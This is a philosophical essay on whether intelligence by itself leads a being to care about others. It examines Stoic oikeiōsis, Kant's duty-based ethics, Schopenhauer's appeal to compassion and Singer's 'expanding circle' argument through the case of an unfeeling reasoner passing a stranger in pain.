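# Whether intelligence alone leads to moral concern for others

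## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether the ability to reason is enough to make a being care about others. Some hold that anyone who thought clearly enough would see that other people's interests matter, and would act accordingly. Others hold that reasoning can only build on concerns a being already has, and that these come from affection, sympathy and living with others. The dispute also draws on psychology, child-rearing and the study of animals.

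Suppose a being reasons better than any human ever has, but it has no affection for anyone, has never had a parent or a friend, and feels nothing when others suffer. On its way to a library to finish a proof, it passes a stranger doubled up on the steps of a railway station. It works out from his posture and breathing that he has a kidney stone, that the pain is severe, and that a phone call would bring help in ten minutes. The being may be able to find a reason to stop simply by thinking well, or the man's pain may be just another fact to it, with no bearing on what it does next.

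The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Altruism* describes a similar encounter. A passer-by meets an off-putting stranger who seems to be in pain, recognises his need, and judges that she ought to offer help. According to the entry, the recognition and the judgement explain the offer, and it adds nothing to say that she also *wanted* to help. That may well be right about her. But an ordinary passer-by grew up among people and was presumably fond of some of them, whereas the reasoner at the station has no such history. The example cannot show whether someone without that history would make the same judgement, or act on it.

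### Intelligence and moral concern

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and find means to ends, whatever the ends are. The reasoner could use the same diagnosis to help the man, to rob him while he cannot resist, or to win a bet about what ails him. Someone who thinks reason can shape our ends can also accept this definition. Kant gave reason a large role in setting ends, but in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) he counted intelligence, wit and judgement among the gifts that become "extremely bad and mischievous" in the service of a bad will. The definition leaves open whether reasoning, carried far enough, would change the ends a being starts with. That is the point in dispute, and a definition of intelligence that included wisdom or kindness would settle it in advance.

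Moral concern means treating another's interests as mattering for their own sake, and not only as a means to one's own ends. It doesn't require sacrifice, and it can exist alongside selfish motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism describes a driver who slows down near playing children partly for their sake and partly for fear of prosecution; her caution still shows concern. Nor does moral concern require warmth. If it were simply a warm feeling, a being without feelings would lack it by definition, and there would be nothing to discuss. Someone who stops for the man on the steps because she takes his pain as a reason to stop has moral concern, even if she feels nothing.

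Much helpful behaviour does not amount to moral concern for others. A reasoner might phone for an ambulance because an injured man's groans interrupt its thinking. Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, children included, because it is good for business. A more intelligent being has more self-interested reasons to help, since it can better foresee the benefits of cooperation and a good reputation. Good behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that an intelligent creature cares about anyone.

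One way to tell concern from prudence is to remove the benefit to the helper and see whether they still help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes experiments that the psychologist Daniel Batson based on this idea. Volunteers watched a person receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Batson varied how easily the volunteers could leave and how much sympathy they felt, either by making the victim seem more like them or by asking them to imagine how the victim felt. People who help only to relieve their own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy, but volunteers with high sympathy were willing to help even then. Critics answer that each experiment rules out one selfish explanation and leaves others. This is fair, though the remaining explanations have to be rather contrived.

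Batson argues against psychological egoism, the view that all human action ultimately aims at the agent's own benefit. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the case of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist must say that she ultimately wanted something for herself, whether she knew it or not. If egoism were true, nobody would have moral concern, and there would be no point in asking whether intelligence produces it. But a parent might set money aside so that her children will prosper long after her death. She will not be there to enjoy the result and cannot be confident of it, so it is much more natural to say that she wants her children to do well than that she wants some satisfaction of her own.

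Concern also differs from knowing what morality requires. The reasoner may know that nearly everyone would blame it for walking on, and may even predict their verdicts in new cases, without having any motive to help. Similarly, an unbeliever can be an expert on a religion's dietary laws without following them. Philosophers call someone who fully understands moral claims but feels no pull from them an amoralist. Whether an amoralist can sincerely judge that he ought to help, or can only report what other people judge, depends on whether motivational internalism is true. This is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right thereby has at least some motive to do it.

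### Empathy, partiality and impartiality

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. The reasoner has a great deal of it, as does a good swindler. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels, and the reasoner has none. Affective empathy can occur without concern for the other person. Psychologists distinguish sympathy, which is sorrow or concern *for* the sufferer, from personal distress, in which another's pain merely makes the observer feel bad. A distressed observer may be too upset to attend to the sufferer. Feelings can also spread without understanding, as when one newborn's crying sets off another's.

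The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy raises the possibility that sympathy may not require sharing another person's feeling, and that a detached recognition that he is in need might be enough. If so, a lack of affective empathy would not by itself prevent the reasoner from caring about the man. But sympathy in this sense is still an emotion, so we would still need an explanation of how a being that starts with no emotions could come to feel it by recognising facts.

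Partiality means giving extra weight to oneself, one's family or one's group because they are one's own. In *The ethics of partiality*, Lange (2022) gives the example of someone who gives two units of happiness to an old friend when they could have given five to a stranger. Common-sense morality permits much partiality and requires some between parents and children. Impartiality means giving like interests equal weight, whoever has them, so that a stranger's pain counts as much as equal pain felt by oneself or one's brother.

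In a looser sense of "impartial", a reasoner can be impartial without caring about anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) sets out a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which a person is impartial toward a group, in a given respect, if their actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose by them. The reasoner is impartial in this sense toward everyone at the station, since it gives all of them a weight of zero. To show that rational beings must care, an argument that they must be impartial would therefore also have to show that somebody's interests count for something. Attempts to define morality by the verdicts of an ideal observer with full knowledge, no emotions and no interests of her own have faced the same difficulty, and critics have doubted that anyone so indifferent would be a judge worth trusting. A father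 who would die for his daughter but step over the man on the steps without a glance has moral concern, even though he is extremely partial. Whether the reasoner would come to count the stranger's pain at all is therefore a separate question from whether it would count that pain equally with its own.

### Two views of where morality comes from

Moral rationalism is the view that reason alone can show us what is right and move us to do it. The Stoics and Kant are its best-known early defenders. On this view, the reasoner already has what it needs both to see that it should stop for the man and to do so.

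Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement and motive rest on feelings such as sympathy. Hume and Darwin were both sentimentalists in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates four claims, none of which entails the others: that feelings explain why people make the moral judgements they do, that moral judgements consist of feelings, that feelings ground the moral facts, and that feelings are the source of moral knowledge. The explanatory claim matters most here. If it is true, the reasoner lacks the feelings that lead people to think it wrong to walk on.

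Rationalists and sentimentalists both give reasoning a large role. Even Hume thought that much reasoning is often needed before a moral feeling can have its proper object. Both sides can therefore agree that reason can establish "this man has a kidney stone and a phone call would help". They disagree about the step from there to "so I should call". Kauppinen, in *What Is Sentimentalism?*, warns that rationalists win the argument too easily if "reasoning" covers any sensitivity to information and "sentiment" covers only raw feeling with no thought in it.

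### Four claims about intelligence and concern

People who disagree about whether intelligence leads to moral concern are often arguing about different claims, and evidence that refutes one claim may not affect another.

The boldest claim is that intelligence guarantees concern, so that any being that reasons well enough will come to treat others' interests as mattering. One clear counterexample would refute this, but no number of intelligent, kind people would prove it. It is hard to agree on a counterexample, because a defender can always answer that a brilliant but callous person has made a mistake in reasoning. That answer is reasonable if the defender can identify the mistake without mentioning the callousness. If the callousness is the only sign of a mistake, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about the reasoner at the station.

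A much more modest claim is that intelligence *tends* to produce concern. A cruel genius would not refute this claim, because a tendency allows exceptions. Evidence would count against it if intelligence and care for others were uncorrelated, among people or across species, or if the correlation disappeared once researchers controlled for upbringing, schooling and security. Any test would need a measure that distinguishes concern from prudence, since a person can treat others well out of self-interest, as Kant's shopkeeper does.

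On another view, moral concern needs feeling to begin, but reasoning alone can extend it. Adam Smith, the economist and moral philosopher, came close to this view. He thought that most of our moral judgements are governed by maxims that reason draws from experience, but that it was "absurd and unintelligible" to derive the *first* perceptions of right and wrong from reason. According to Kauppinen, the best evidence against Smith would be people who lack the relevant sentiments altogether but still make genuine moral judgements. For moral concern, the equivalent would be a person who never had such feelings but still cares about others' interests. Even that case would need careful interpretation, because someone who never felt sympathy might have learned concern from a community that did. Rottman (2019), in *The space between rationalism and sentimentalism*, makes the related point that evolution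 or upbringing can produce moral intuitions without emotion, so the absence of feeling does not show that they came from reasoning. The view's other claim, that reasoning alone can extend concern, would be in doubt if people only ever cared about those for whom they felt something.

The last claim is that concern needs feeling throughout. Evidence against it would come from people who once had the usual feelings, lost them through illness or injury, and went on caring about others for their own sake. The crudest version of the claim, that each caring act requires its own moment of feeling, is already doubtful from ordinary life. A nurse in a war zone may train herself to feel little when the wounded cry out so that she can treat more of them, and she hardly stops caring about them by doing so. A defender can reply that her compassion is in the background and will return, which is why permanent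 loss would be the better test. Experiments on passing emotions also bear only on the crudest version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on sentimentalism reports Joshua May's argument that irrelevant feelings, such as disgust at a foul smell, have only minor effects on people's moral judgements. This is a problem for the view that gut reactions drive every verdict, but disgust at a smell was never a likely source of concern for someone in pain.

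Some of these claims are compatible. One can believe that concern must begin in feeling and also that intelligence tends to widen it. But if concern must begin in feeling and intelligence guarantees concern, then a highly intelligent being without feelings is impossible.

### Three questions

Biologists, psychologists and historians study how concern arose in humans, which is a question about the past. A second question is whether a mind could have intelligence without concern. This is about what is possible, and it includes minds with a history quite unlike ours. A third question is whether reason justifies concern, which is about what a being has good reason to do, whatever it in fact does.

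Suppose researchers established that human concern for others began with parents' feelings for helpless infants and spread from there. That would answer the historical question, but not whether the reasoner, which never had a parent or a child, could come to care about the man on the steps in some other way. Something that arose one way in our species may be able to arise differently elsewhere. The history also wouldn't settle whether the reasoner makes a mistake if it walks past him. People may have first learned to count in order to keep track of goats, but that has no bearing on whether a theorem about prime numbers is true. Even a sound argument that the reasoner ought to stop wouldn't show that it will, since people can accept a good argument for giving up smoking and still smoke.

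Kant made this distinction between origin and justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* discusses private notes in which he granted that theories of moral feeling give a compelling account of how people actually judge one another's actions, but denied that these theories could justify those judgements or supply the standard that ought to guide them.

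## The Stoics and Kant: moral concern as a product of reason

Unlike Kant, the Stoics thought that the way concern for others grows in a human being also shows how a human being ought to live. Their school began in Athens around 300 BC, and much of what survives comes from its Roman period, above all from Epictetus, a former slave, and Marcus Aurelius, who became emperor in 161. The Stoics taught that virtue, a perfected state of reason, is the only good. They called health, money, reputation and even survival "indifferents" because none of these makes a life good or bad, though a sensible person will usually choose health over sickness. Although they did not think illness made a stranger's life bad, they held that everyone has duties to every other human being, and that we have these duties because we are rational.

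### Marcus Aurelius on shared reason

The emperor Marcus Aurelius gives the most compressed argument for this view in the *Meditations*, notes he wrote for his own use. If human beings have intellect in common, he argues, they also share reason, including the reason that tells them what to do and what not to do, and so they share a law. People who share a law are fellow citizens of one political community. The world is the only such community to which the whole human race belongs, so he concludes that "the world is in a manner a state".

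The Stoic argument depends on what it means for people to have reason in common. If they share it only as strangers share a blood group, each of them simply has some, and this gives nobody a stake in anybody else. The Stoics thought people share reason more as neighbours share a single wall. They believed that a divine breath, *pneuma*, runs through the whole cosmos and that each human mind is a portion of it. Gisela Striker, a historian of ancient philosophy, objected to one interpretation along these lines that concern for my glass of water is not concern for yours, or for all the water in the universe. Klein, in *The Stoic Argument from Oikeiōsis*, replies that the universe's water is not one continuous thing, whereas Stoic *pneuma* is. The reply is fair to the Stoics, but it makes the argument depend on a physics that almost nobody now accepts. Even if that physics were true, the reasoner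 at the station could accept that the sick man's mind was continuous with its own and still ask why that should matter to it.

The move from reasoning to commands is harder to defend. Two opposing generals may reason equally well from the same maps and still give orders that would destroy each other's armies, because their aims differ. Marcus needs reason to set aims, and to set the same ones for everybody. Hume denied that reason can do this, but Kant spent much of his moral philosophy trying to show that it can.

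A command that everyone shares also need not tell them to care about each other. Everyone could obey the rule "look after yourself first". Sharing a law does not make people fellow citizens, either. When Turkey adopted most of the Swiss civil code in 1926, its people did not become Swiss citizens. Marcus could answer that the cosmic law, unlike a borrowed code, has a single lawgiver who rules over everyone, but he would then be relying on Stoic theology as well as Stoic physics.

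The argument so far does not settle what the citizens of a world-state owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marcus Aurelius* notes that Marcus transfers the ordinary expectations of citizenship to citizenship of the cosmos. Concern for others enters the argument here, and it comes from civic life, since the premises about reason don't supply it. A reasoner who had not grown up with obligations to fellow citizens would take "citizen of the cosmos" only as a classification, without the duties that Marcus attaches to it.

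According to the encyclopedia, we should ask what effect Marcus wanted each thought to have on himself. He was not trying to convince someone outside human society. For example, he begins a list of ten remedies for anger with a reminder that human beings exist for each other's sake. The argument may have worked very well for a man who already accepted Stoicism and found his colleagues irritating.

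### From self-preservation to love of offspring

The Stoics began their account of where concern comes from with newborn animals. They called the process *oikeiōsis*, from the Greek for "household". Klein translates it as "appropriation". A creature comes to treat something as belonging to it, in the way that kin or property does, and so as a fit object of its care. It treats itself this way first. Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of the philosophers, reports the Stoic view that an animal's first impulse is to preserve itself, because nature has given it an awareness of its own constitution and a concern for it. Without being taught, it avoids what would harm it and seeks what suits it. The Stoics denied that it seeks pleasure, which they regarded as a by-product of getting what it needs. In human beings, reason develops later, and Diogenes calls it the "craftsman of impulse", implying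 that it shapes impulses that are already there.

Some of that material is parental love. In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a Stoic speaker traces all human society back to parents' love for their children. He argues that nature would contradict itself if it wanted animals to have young but did not care whether the young were loved, and he points to the effort that even beasts put into their offspring. On his account, goodwill spreads from this beginning until no human being should seem a stranger to another, simply because both are human. He adds that ants, bees and storks also do things for others, as does a small crab that lives in the shell of a mollusc, the pinna, and seems to warn it of danger. He describes the world as a common city of gods and men, in which a good person puts the general advantage before his own, only after discussing parental love and these animals.

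The Stoics, who are usually classed as rationalists, started their account of human fellowship from natural affection. Scholars have long puzzled over how they got from an animal that looks after itself to a sage who cares about mankind. Klein describes two main camps. One holds that the sage is still preserving himself, but now as a rational being. Some scholars in this camp suspect that the Stoics added concern for others later, as a separate part of the theory. The other camp holds that a person's motives change completely when reason matures, which makes it hard to explain why the Stoics discussed newborn animals at all.

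Klein's own solution is that the first impulse was never narrowly selfish. An animal seeks to preserve its constitution, in particular the ruling part of its soul, and this constitution serves as a template for everything that is fitting for it to do. A hen flees from predators because of the kind of animal it is, and the crab cooperates with the mollusc for the same reason. On this reading, human parents do not have to move from self-concern to concern for their children, because caring for children is already part of acting as a human being.

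This makes the Stoic theory more coherent, but less helpful to anyone who hopes that reason alone will produce concern for others. If what a creature should care about depends on its constitution, a rational creature with no young, kin or fellows could examine itself with perfect accuracy and find no reason to care about the man on the steps. To argue that it should care, a Stoic would have to claim that its reason is a fragment of cosmic reason, which again relies on Stoic physics. Ward (2024) argues in *The Appeal to Nature in Cicero's De finibus* that Cicero himself rejected the Stoics' attempt to infer the human good from the behaviour of infants and animals.

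### Hierocles' circles

Hierocles, a Stoic of the early second century, gave practical advice on how to extend the affection people start with. *Hierocles the Stoic* (Ramelli, 2009) collects his surviving work. He wrote that each of us stands at the centre of a set of circles. The smallest surrounds the mind and holds the body and whatever serves it. The next holds parents, siblings, wife and children, and the one after that holds uncles, aunts, grandparents, cousins, nephews and nieces. Further circles hold more distant relatives, then people of the same district, tribe and city, then people of neighbouring cities and the same nation. The largest holds the entire human race.

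Hierocles advised his readers to keep drawing the circles in towards the centre by treating the people in each circle as they would treat those in the next one in. He told them to honour an uncle as they would a parent, and a distant relative as they would an uncle. He suggested calling cousins "brothers" and uncles and aunts "fathers" and "mothers", because the names both show affection and strengthen it. He admitted that goodwill is somewhat weaker towards more distant relatives, and asked only that people try to shorten the distance. This would reduce partiality but fall far short of giving everyone equal weight. He thought it the height of madness to court the friendship of strangers while neglecting one's own brothers. Other Stoics also accepted that some things are a person's own. Cicero reports that they compared the world to a theatre, which is open to all, though the seat a person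 has taken is still his.

Hierocles has another device that relies less on affection. He says that to work out how to treat someone, you should imagine that you are that person and that person is you. A master will treat a slave well if he considers how he would want a master to behave if he were the slave. A reasoner could do this exercise brilliantly and learn exactly what a sick man wants, but would still need a reason to give it to him. Hierocles assumes that his readers already have one.

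Hierocles's circles have the same limit. His method moves distant people to where affection already is, so someone with nobody in the inner circles would have nowhere to move them. Calling a stranger "brother" affects only people for whom the word means more than shared parents. Hierocles does give reason a large part, saying that it "appropriates strangers" and wins us allies who aren't related to us by blood. But that fits much better with the view that concern begins in feeling and is extended by reason than with the view that intelligence guarantees concern.

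### Epictetus on loving a child

The Stoics have a reputation for coldness, in large part because of one passage in Epictetus's *The Handbook*. Epictetus advises anyone who is fond of a jug to remember that it is a jug, so that they will not be upset when it breaks. He then applies the same advice to a wife or child, writing that if you "say that it is a human being whom you are kissing", you will not be disturbed when they die. Elsewhere in the book, he compares a family to the shellfish and bulbs that a ship's passenger picks up on shore and must drop when the captain calls.

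A very different conversation appears in the *Discourses*, in the chapter *Of natural affection* (Perseus edition). An official tells Epictetus that when his small daughter fell dangerously ill, he could not bear to be with her and ran away until he heard that she had recovered. He says he acted naturally, as most fathers would. Epictetus replies that diseases are common too, but nobody thinks they are good for the body. He gets the man to agree that affection and reason are both natural and right, and that they do not conflict. He then asks whether the man left because he loved his daughter. Her mother, nurse and tutor love her too. If love were a reason to leave, they should all have left, and the girl might have died among people who cared nothing for her. Epictetus asks whether the father would want his own family to love him so much that they abandoned him when he was ill, and suggests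 he might wish for that kind of love from his enemies instead.

The two passages can be reconciled. Epictetus objects to the official's panic, which made him useless to his daughter, rather than to his love for her. He traces the panic to a mistaken judgement, since the Stoics held that we act and feel as we do because of how things seem to us. They rejected distress that rests on the belief that a loss is a true evil, but they kept affection and the duty to sit at a sick child's bedside. The popular picture of a Stoic, which the Vulcans of *Star Trek* largely follow, leaves out this affection and duty. The Stoics wanted moral concern without much affective empathy. Epictetus nearly says this when he tells his readers to show sympathy to a grieving man, and even lament with him, but to take care not to lament inwardly.

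Believing that health and wealth are not real goods may make people fairer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tad Brennan's point that someone who thinks such things are good will want them for herself, whereas a Stoic can ask calmly how justice would distribute them. But the same belief makes helping the man on the steps seem less important, since relieving his pain does him no true good if the pain does him no true harm. A Stoic would answer that health still accords with his nature, and that this is reason enough to choose it for him, as one would for oneself. This answer is consistent, but the man might prefer a helper who thought his kidney stones were bad for him.

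### Kant's philanthropist

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant praised the Stoic sage who wants a friend so that he can rescue someone, but who asks "What is it to me?" when he cannot save his friend. Kant argued that if I share another person's suffering when I can do nothing about it, two people suffer instead of one, and there can't be a duty to add to the world's ills. Unlike the Stoics, who started from parental love, Kant looked for a motive to help others that does not depend on affection.

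Kant's best-known illustration is in the *Fundamental Principles*, now usually called the *Groundwork*. He describes people so sympathetic by temperament that they enjoy spreading happiness, with no motive of vanity or gain. He says their actions are right and amiable and deserve praise and encouragement, but have no true moral worth. He then imagines that such a person loses all sympathy through grief. This man can still help people in distress, but their distress no longer moves him. If he overcomes his numbness and helps simply because it is his duty, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant also describes a man who is honest but by nature cold and indifferent to suffering, and who helps anyway. In Kant's view, this man can give himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could.

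Kant compares sympathy with the love of honour, which happens to lead to the right action in some cases and not in others. The philosopher Barbara Herman illustrated this in 1981 with a sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load, late at night, at the back door of an art museum. The sympathetic person feels the same impulse to help whether the other is a porter or a thief. A person acting from duty helps because helping is right, so her motive is tied to the rightness of what she does. Kant imagines a philanthropist who has lost his sympathy to show that duty is a sufficient motive by itself. He does not say that duty can motivate us only when sympathy is absent, though generations of readers have taken him to mean that we should help people through gritted teeth.

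One may still doubt whether the cold man cares about the person he helps. In the philosopher Michael Stocker's example, a friend visits you in hospital and cheers you up, until you learn that he came because he thought it was his duty. You might well feel that he came for the sake of duty and not for yours. Kant answers that the duty of beneficence is a duty to make other people's ends one's own, so a person who fulfils it does treat their interests as mattering for their own sake. Since moral concern doesn't require warmth, the cold man has it. But there may be no one like him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant and Hume notes that Kant himself doubted that anyone had ever acted from duty alone.

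### Testing a refusal to help

Kant thought a person could find out what duty requires by testing the principle behind an intended action, which he called its maxim. The test is whether the person could will that everybody act on that maxim, as if it were a law of nature. In one of his examples, a man whose life is going well sees others in hardship whom he could easily help, and thinks it is none of his business. He won't rob or envy them, but he does not care to contribute to their welfare.

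To apply the test, the man first imagines a world in which everybody refuses to help others. Such a world is possible, and Kant even thought that the human race might get along better in it than in one where people talk a lot about benevolence but cheat each other when they can. By contrast, the maxim of making false promises to get money cannot even exist as a universal law, because if everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise and no one could get money this way.

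The man runs into difficulty when he tries to *will* the world he has imagined. He has ends of his own and limited powers, so he may sometimes need other people's help to achieve something that matters to him. Anyone who rationally wills an end also wills the necessary means. He therefore wills that help be available to him, but his universal law would ensure that it is not. His will conflicts with itself, so he must give up the maxim.

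Kant's test rules out a policy of never helping, but leaves people largely free to decide whom to help and how much. Kant also allowed people to do more for those close to them, so the test does not establish impartiality. And it applies only to beings that might need help. A being with no needs, or with unlimited power to meet them, could consistently will a world without help. Kant seems to have accepted this, since in *The Metaphysics of Morals* he bases beneficence on the fact that human beings are rational beings with needs who share one dwelling place. The reasoner on its way to the library would probably not escape the duty to help, because it depends on other people at least for books, but a completely self-sufficient reasoner might.

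### A law for all rational beings

Kant nevertheless insisted that the moral law holds for every rational being, human or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant and Hume gives his reasons. Moral requirements are unconditional, so nobody can escape one by saying that they do not feel like it. Feelings vary, and if duty rested on them, the tender-hearted would have more duties than the callous. Even if everyone felt alike, this would be an accident. God could have made us feel the calm approval for cruelty that we (allegedly) feel for kindness now, and that would not have made cruelty right. Kant concluded that the law can come only from reason, which all rational beings have. He called this *autonomy*, meaning that a rational will gives the law to itself.

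The point about the callous is a good one, since it would be strange if the reasoner had no duty to phone for help just because it lacked the feeling that makes other people want to. But the argument shows only what morality must be like if it binds unconditionally. A sentimentalist can reply that morality does not bind unconditionally, and that the reasoner is making no mistake, however much we may deplore it.

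Kant also has to explain how a moral law could move anyone to act. His answer is respect, a feeling that he describes as "self-wrought by a rational concept". Respect comes from recognising that the law has authority over us, whereas other feelings come from objects that attract or frighten us. It hurts because the law strikes down our self-conceit, and it uplifts because our own reason lays down that law. Some scholars think that reason moves the will directly, and that respect is what this feels like. Others think that recognising the law produces the feeling, which then moves the will. If the second group is right, Kant agrees with Hume that people do not act without feeling but, unlike Hume, thinks that reason can produce the feeling by itself.

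Kant admitted that he could not explain how a thought could produce a feeling in this way. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he also says that respect presupposes sensibility, the capacity for desires and feelings that might conflict with the law. A perfectly good being with no such desires would do what is right without needing respect for the law. A reasoner with no feelings at all would be good in this way only if it had the kind of reason that lays down the moral law, and some of Kant's other writings imply that a very intelligent being might not have it.

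### Clever devils and the morally dead

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they had understanding. Each devil needs laws for its own protection but would secretly like to exempt itself from them. The task is to design a constitution under which their selfish aims check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. Kant thinks this can be done without anyone becoming morally better. Like his honest shopkeeper, the devils would act out of self-interest. They would keep contracts and pay taxes, and where the law was well enforced, one might even call an ambulance for another, all without caring about each other.

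In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant goes further. He says that the most rational being in the world might still need incentives from its inclinations in order to act, and might reflect with the greatest care on how to satisfy them without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. So on Kant's own view, intelligence in the sense of finding means to ends does not guarantee moral concern. Concern comes from *pure practical reason*, the ability to act on a principle because it could be a law for everyone. This distinction makes his position more plausible, but it also raises the worry that he has defined "reason" to include morality. To answer that worry, a Kantian has to show that anyone who deliberates about what to do is already committed to more than the devils are. Several modern philosophers have tried to show this with arguments from consistency.

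*The Metaphysics of Morals* complicates the view that moral concern is a product of reason. Kant lists four "moral endowments" that a person needs to be receptive to duty at all: moral feeling, conscience, love of human beings, and respect for oneself. He says nobody can have a duty to acquire them, because a person who lacked them could not feel bound by any duty. He calls someone with no moral feeling "morally dead".

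Kant holds that an agent needs certain feelings before duty can reach it, but these feelings are not ordinary sympathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant and Hume, he holds that we become aware of them only through our consciousness of the moral law, so they are how creatures like us register what reason demands. This weakens the objection a sentimentalist could make, that Kant concedes most of what matters if duty cannot reach a reasoner without feelings. Kant also says that if we help people often enough, we will come to love them, which reverses the usual order. He gives ordinary sympathy a lesser role. He thinks we have an indirect duty to cultivate it, by visiting sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them, because nature gave it to us to do what the thought of duty alone "might not accomplish".

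So Kant says that reason can produce the feeling it needs in a being capable of feeling. He does not quite say that a being without any feeling would come to care. The reasoner lacks affection and sympathy but might still be able to feel respect, in which case Kant thinks it has all it needs. He would presumably class a reasoner that could not feel respect with the morally dead.

### Schopenhauer's objection

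Arthur Schopenhauer attacked this approach in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840). He thought that only something real and felt can move a person to act, especially against a force as strong as egoism, and that a law consisting only of the form of universality cannot. He argued that Kant himself relies on egoism to show that a man must not refuse help, because Kant asks the man to consider that he might need help one day. This makes the supposedly pure law a bargain, and a man confident enough in his own strength could reject it and happily will a world in which nobody helps anybody. Schopenhauer concluded that the true source of moral action is compassion.

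Kantians have a good answer to the charge of bargaining. If I walk past the man on the steps, I do not cause everyone else to walk past me. My chances of getting help stay about the same, especially if nobody sees me. A purely self-interested person would notice this and keep walking, so self-interest cannot be what makes anyone act on the result of Kant's test. My own needs come into the test only to show what I am already committed to willing. My fault, as Kant describes it, is that I want the law to hold for everyone else but make an exception for myself.

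The strong man, who expects never to need help, is a harder case. Herman replied in a 1984 article that the test does not depend on how likely he is to need it. Nobody with limited powers can be certain of never needing help, and there are some ends, such as staying alive and able to act, that he cannot simply give up when he needs help to achieve them. Even if he turned out never to need help, that would not make his will consistent. This seems right for human beings, but it does not resolve the case of a fully self-sufficient being.

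Kant still has to answer the charge that a formal law moves nobody, since someone can see that he is making an exception of himself and not mind. To show that reason can move people, Kant imagines a man whose prince orders him to give false evidence against an honest man, and threatens him with immediate execution if he refuses. The man may not dare to say that he *would* refuse, but he will admit without hesitation that he *could*, and Kant thinks he knows this only because he knows that he ought to. Most readers probably recognise themselves in this example. But the man presumably has ordinary human feelings, and Schopenhauer could say that pity for the innocent victim, or horror at the thought of having killed him, makes refusal seem possible. To tell these explanations apart, one would need someone who had no fellow feeling and still refused to lie. Kant doubted that anyone could identify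 such a case with certainty, because even the most careful self-examination may overlook a hidden motive of self-love.

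## Modern arguments that consistent reasoning leads to impartial concern

Since 1970, several philosophers have tried to derive concern for others from the rule against contradicting oneself, which even Kant's clever devils would accept. They argue that a being that treats its own pain as a reason to act cannot consistently treat someone else's equal pain as no reason at all. None of these arguments depends on Stoic physics, and some are meant to establish impartiality as well as concern.

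### Singer's escalator

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He begins with early humans who, like other social animals, already help their relatives and those who help them in return. They then learn to talk and to ask one another for reasons. In his example, a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, but says that nobody may take hers. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at the next without explaining itself, but the woman's neighbours can ask her what the difference is. From there the argument runs as follows:

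1. Someone who defends her conduct to a group has to offer a reason that the whole group could accept. "It benefits me" will not do, because it gives nobody else grounds to agree.
2. She therefore needs a reason that would hold whoever was in her place. A warrior may say that his skill in battle entitles him to extra nuts, but he must then allow the same to any equally good warrior, and accept fewer nuts when his own skill declines.
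3. By arguing like this, she comes to see her interests as one set among the many in her group, and no more important just because they are hers. The same goes for the interests of her relatives and her village.
4. She can then ask why her society's interests should matter more than those of other societies. If she can only answer "because it is my society", her answer is as weak as "because it is mine", which she has already given up.
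5. She must therefore give equal weight to the like interests of all human beings. Since many animals also feel pleasure and pain, she has no good reason to stop at her own species.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. Once people step onto it, they do not choose how far it takes them. Thomas Hobbes, for example, is said to have opened a copy of Euclid at the 47th theorem, sworn that it was impossible, and followed the proof back from theorem to theorem until he had to believe it. Similarly, people who cut notches in sticks to keep count had no idea that counting would lead to square roots and prime numbers.

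Singer thinks the history of ethics shows a similar progression. The inscription on a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC honours a man who killed seven enemies in battle and describes him as having brought sorrow to no one on earth. Plato later proposed that Greeks should stop enslaving other Greeks, but he still accepted the enslavement of non-Greeks. The French state used to confiscate a foreigner's property in France when the owner died. The revolutionary assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's code restored it for citizens of countries that treated the French the same way, and France abolished it permanently in 1819.

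Singer also points out that Rabbi Hillel, Confucius and the *Mahabharata* each put some version of the golden rule at the centre of ethics, which would be surprising if reason had played no part. Roger Crisp, in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), is not convinced, because these traditions mostly deal with people's roles and with returning good for good, which is very different from giving everyone's interests equal weight. He adds that an egoist could cite the same traditions, since they also treat some self-love as reasonable.

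In 1981 Singer predicted that wherever there are rational, social beings, even in a remote galaxy, their standards of conduct would tend towards impartiality, though he allowed that the forces holding this tendency back might be much stronger or weaker there than here. The beings must be social because the argument starts when somebody asks for a justification and the person who gives it needs the others to agree. A solitary intelligence would never be in that position, however well it reasoned. The reasoner at the station does live among people, but if it has never needed anyone's agreement, it may never have begun the reasoning that leads towards impartiality. Singer says that he is asking how a group might choose a morality, which is a different question from what is rational for one individual.

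Singer later found a gap in the argument, even as it applies to a group. In an afterword to the 2011 edition, he writes that "my interests are one set among many" describes the world, whereas "my interests are no more important than yours" is a value judgement. In the 1981 book, he had dismissed rival moral principles as mere preferences, arguing that objective values would be very strange. By that standard, equal consideration is a mere preference too, and Singer concluded that his argument did not succeed.

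### Stopping at the edge of the group

Critics had already attacked the move from concern for one's own group to concern for everyone. In *Reason, Human Beings and the Houyhnhnms* (1988), Anne Maclean denied that anything in "the autonomy of reasoning" must lead us to a fully universal point of view. That is Singer's phrase for the way a line of reasoning, once begun, continues beyond its original purpose.

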